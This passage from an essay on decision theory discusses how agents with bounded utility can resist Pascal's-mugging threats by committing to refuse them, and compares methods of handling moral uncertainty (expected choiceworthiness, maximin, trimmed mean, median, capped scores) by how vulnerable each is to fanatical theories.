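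Commitment matters more with threats, because someone who makes threats for profit gains nothing by threatening an agent known to refuse. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a million to a threat of enormous harm and can pay 1,000 units to avoid it. An agent with the two-sided bounded function and k = 10^12 pays, since the payment lowers its utility by only 10^-9. But if paying attracts a thousand similar threats, the agent pays a million units in total, which lowers its utility by about 10^-6. If a known policy of refusing would reduce the probability that anyone carries out such a threat to 10^-12, the policy would lower expected utility by at most about 10^-12, so the agent should commit to refusing. Commitment therefore strengthens bounded utility against opponents with believable stories, where it is weakest.

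The same commitment doesn't appeal to an agent that takes payoffs at face value. If the threatened harm is 10^30 units, a remaining probability of 10^-12 still gives an expected loss of 10^18, so the agent would rather give up a million units. A designer could force the agent to refuse, but would then have to specify which offers count as threats, and an opponent could describe his demand as a request for a donation to prevent a disaster. Commitment also can't deter natural risks or opponents who don't know or care about it. Because an agent bound to its plans may have to carry them out in terrible circumstances, as with the refused rescue, the designer should commit it only to refusing specific kinds of demand.

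### Doubt about the rule itself

An opponent who can't beat the rule may still undermine the agent's confidence in it. Beckstead and Thomas used Harsanyi's theorem to show that an agent that weighs theories of value by expected utility is fanatical if it gives any weight to a fanatical theory. Their argument doesn't require the agent to have an independent way of comparing the stakes under different theories. The opponent therefore needs only a philosophical argument good enough to leave the agent with some doubt, rather than evidence of magic powers.

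They see this as a possible objection to using expected utility for such doubts, and mention two alternatives. The agent could follow whichever theory it finds most probable, or its preferences might not have to reflect this kind of doubt at all.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of combining moral theories formally. In its example, a firefighting robot can enter a room on the left, where four people may be trapped, or save one person on the right. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory that gives left a score of −1 and right −2. It has 0.01 credence in a theory of strict duties that gives left −10,000 and right −1,000. Right has the higher weighted average, −11.98 compared with −100.99 for left, because of the theory in which the robot has only 0.01 credence.

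They call a method of combining theories k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would dictate the ranking. Here k is a level of credence below one half, not the scale of a utility function. They prove the following results:

| Method | How it ranks an option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | by the credence-weighted average of its scores | fanatical at every k, however small |
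| Maximin | by its lowest score under any theory | fanatical at every k, however small |
| Trimmed mean | by the average after removing up to a fixed share of credence from each end | fanatical only above that share |
| Highest median | by its credence-weighted median score | not fanatical at any k below one half |

Trimming a tenth from each end removes the theory of strict duties, and the robot goes left. The median gives the same answer. But under the median, a theory with more than half the credence settles every choice, however much is at stake according to the others. Szabo and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and suggest moderate trimming instead. Moderate trimming resembles tail discounting and has a similar weakness, since an opponent can defeat it by raising the total credence in fanatical theories above the share that the agent trims.

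Baker examines whether the first method in the table, averaging across theories, can avoid fanaticism by borrowing solutions from decision theory. Requiring every theory to have bounded scores doesn't work, because an agent with real doubts will give some credence to a theory on which every additional life counts equally. Ignoring theories that the agent knows to be false isn't enough either. We may know that the mugger has no magic powers, but any moral theory has amplified versions that recommend the same acts for the same reasons and differ only in assigning higher stakes, so we couldn't use their verdicts or explanations to work out which version is right.

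He finds it more promising to cap how much any score can count. In his example, an agent has 0.99999 credence in a moderate theory, which scores two acts at 10 and 5, and 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, which scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. Averaging the scores gives about 10 for the first act and 15 for the second, so the agent follows the fanatical theory. If the agent first passes each score through a function that levels off at 100, the averages are 9.97 and 5, and it follows the moderate theory.

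Baker has two objections to this repair. First, a ceiling can hide real differences in stakes. If 100,000 is at stake under a theory with a credence of 0.49, and 10,000 under a theory with a credence of 0.51, both stakes count as about 100, and the agent follows the second theory because its credence is higher. Second, the agent should be unsure whether the ceiling itself is right. If it weighs the rule with the ceiling against the rule without it, the stakes can again be far higher under the rule without it.

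Another proposal is to rescale the theories statistically before averaging them. Baker argues that this avoids fanaticism only by making the agent insensitive to how much is at stake. He concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness looks much less plausible than non-fanatical rivals.

One way to stop the doubts from returning is to deny that any further rule governs uncertainty about decision rules, a possibility that Baker mentions but leaves open. A designer can do this by giving the agent one decision rule and not letting it average that rule with others. The agent could still believe that the rule might be wrong and tell the designer so, but an opponent couldn't use that belief to change the agent's choices.
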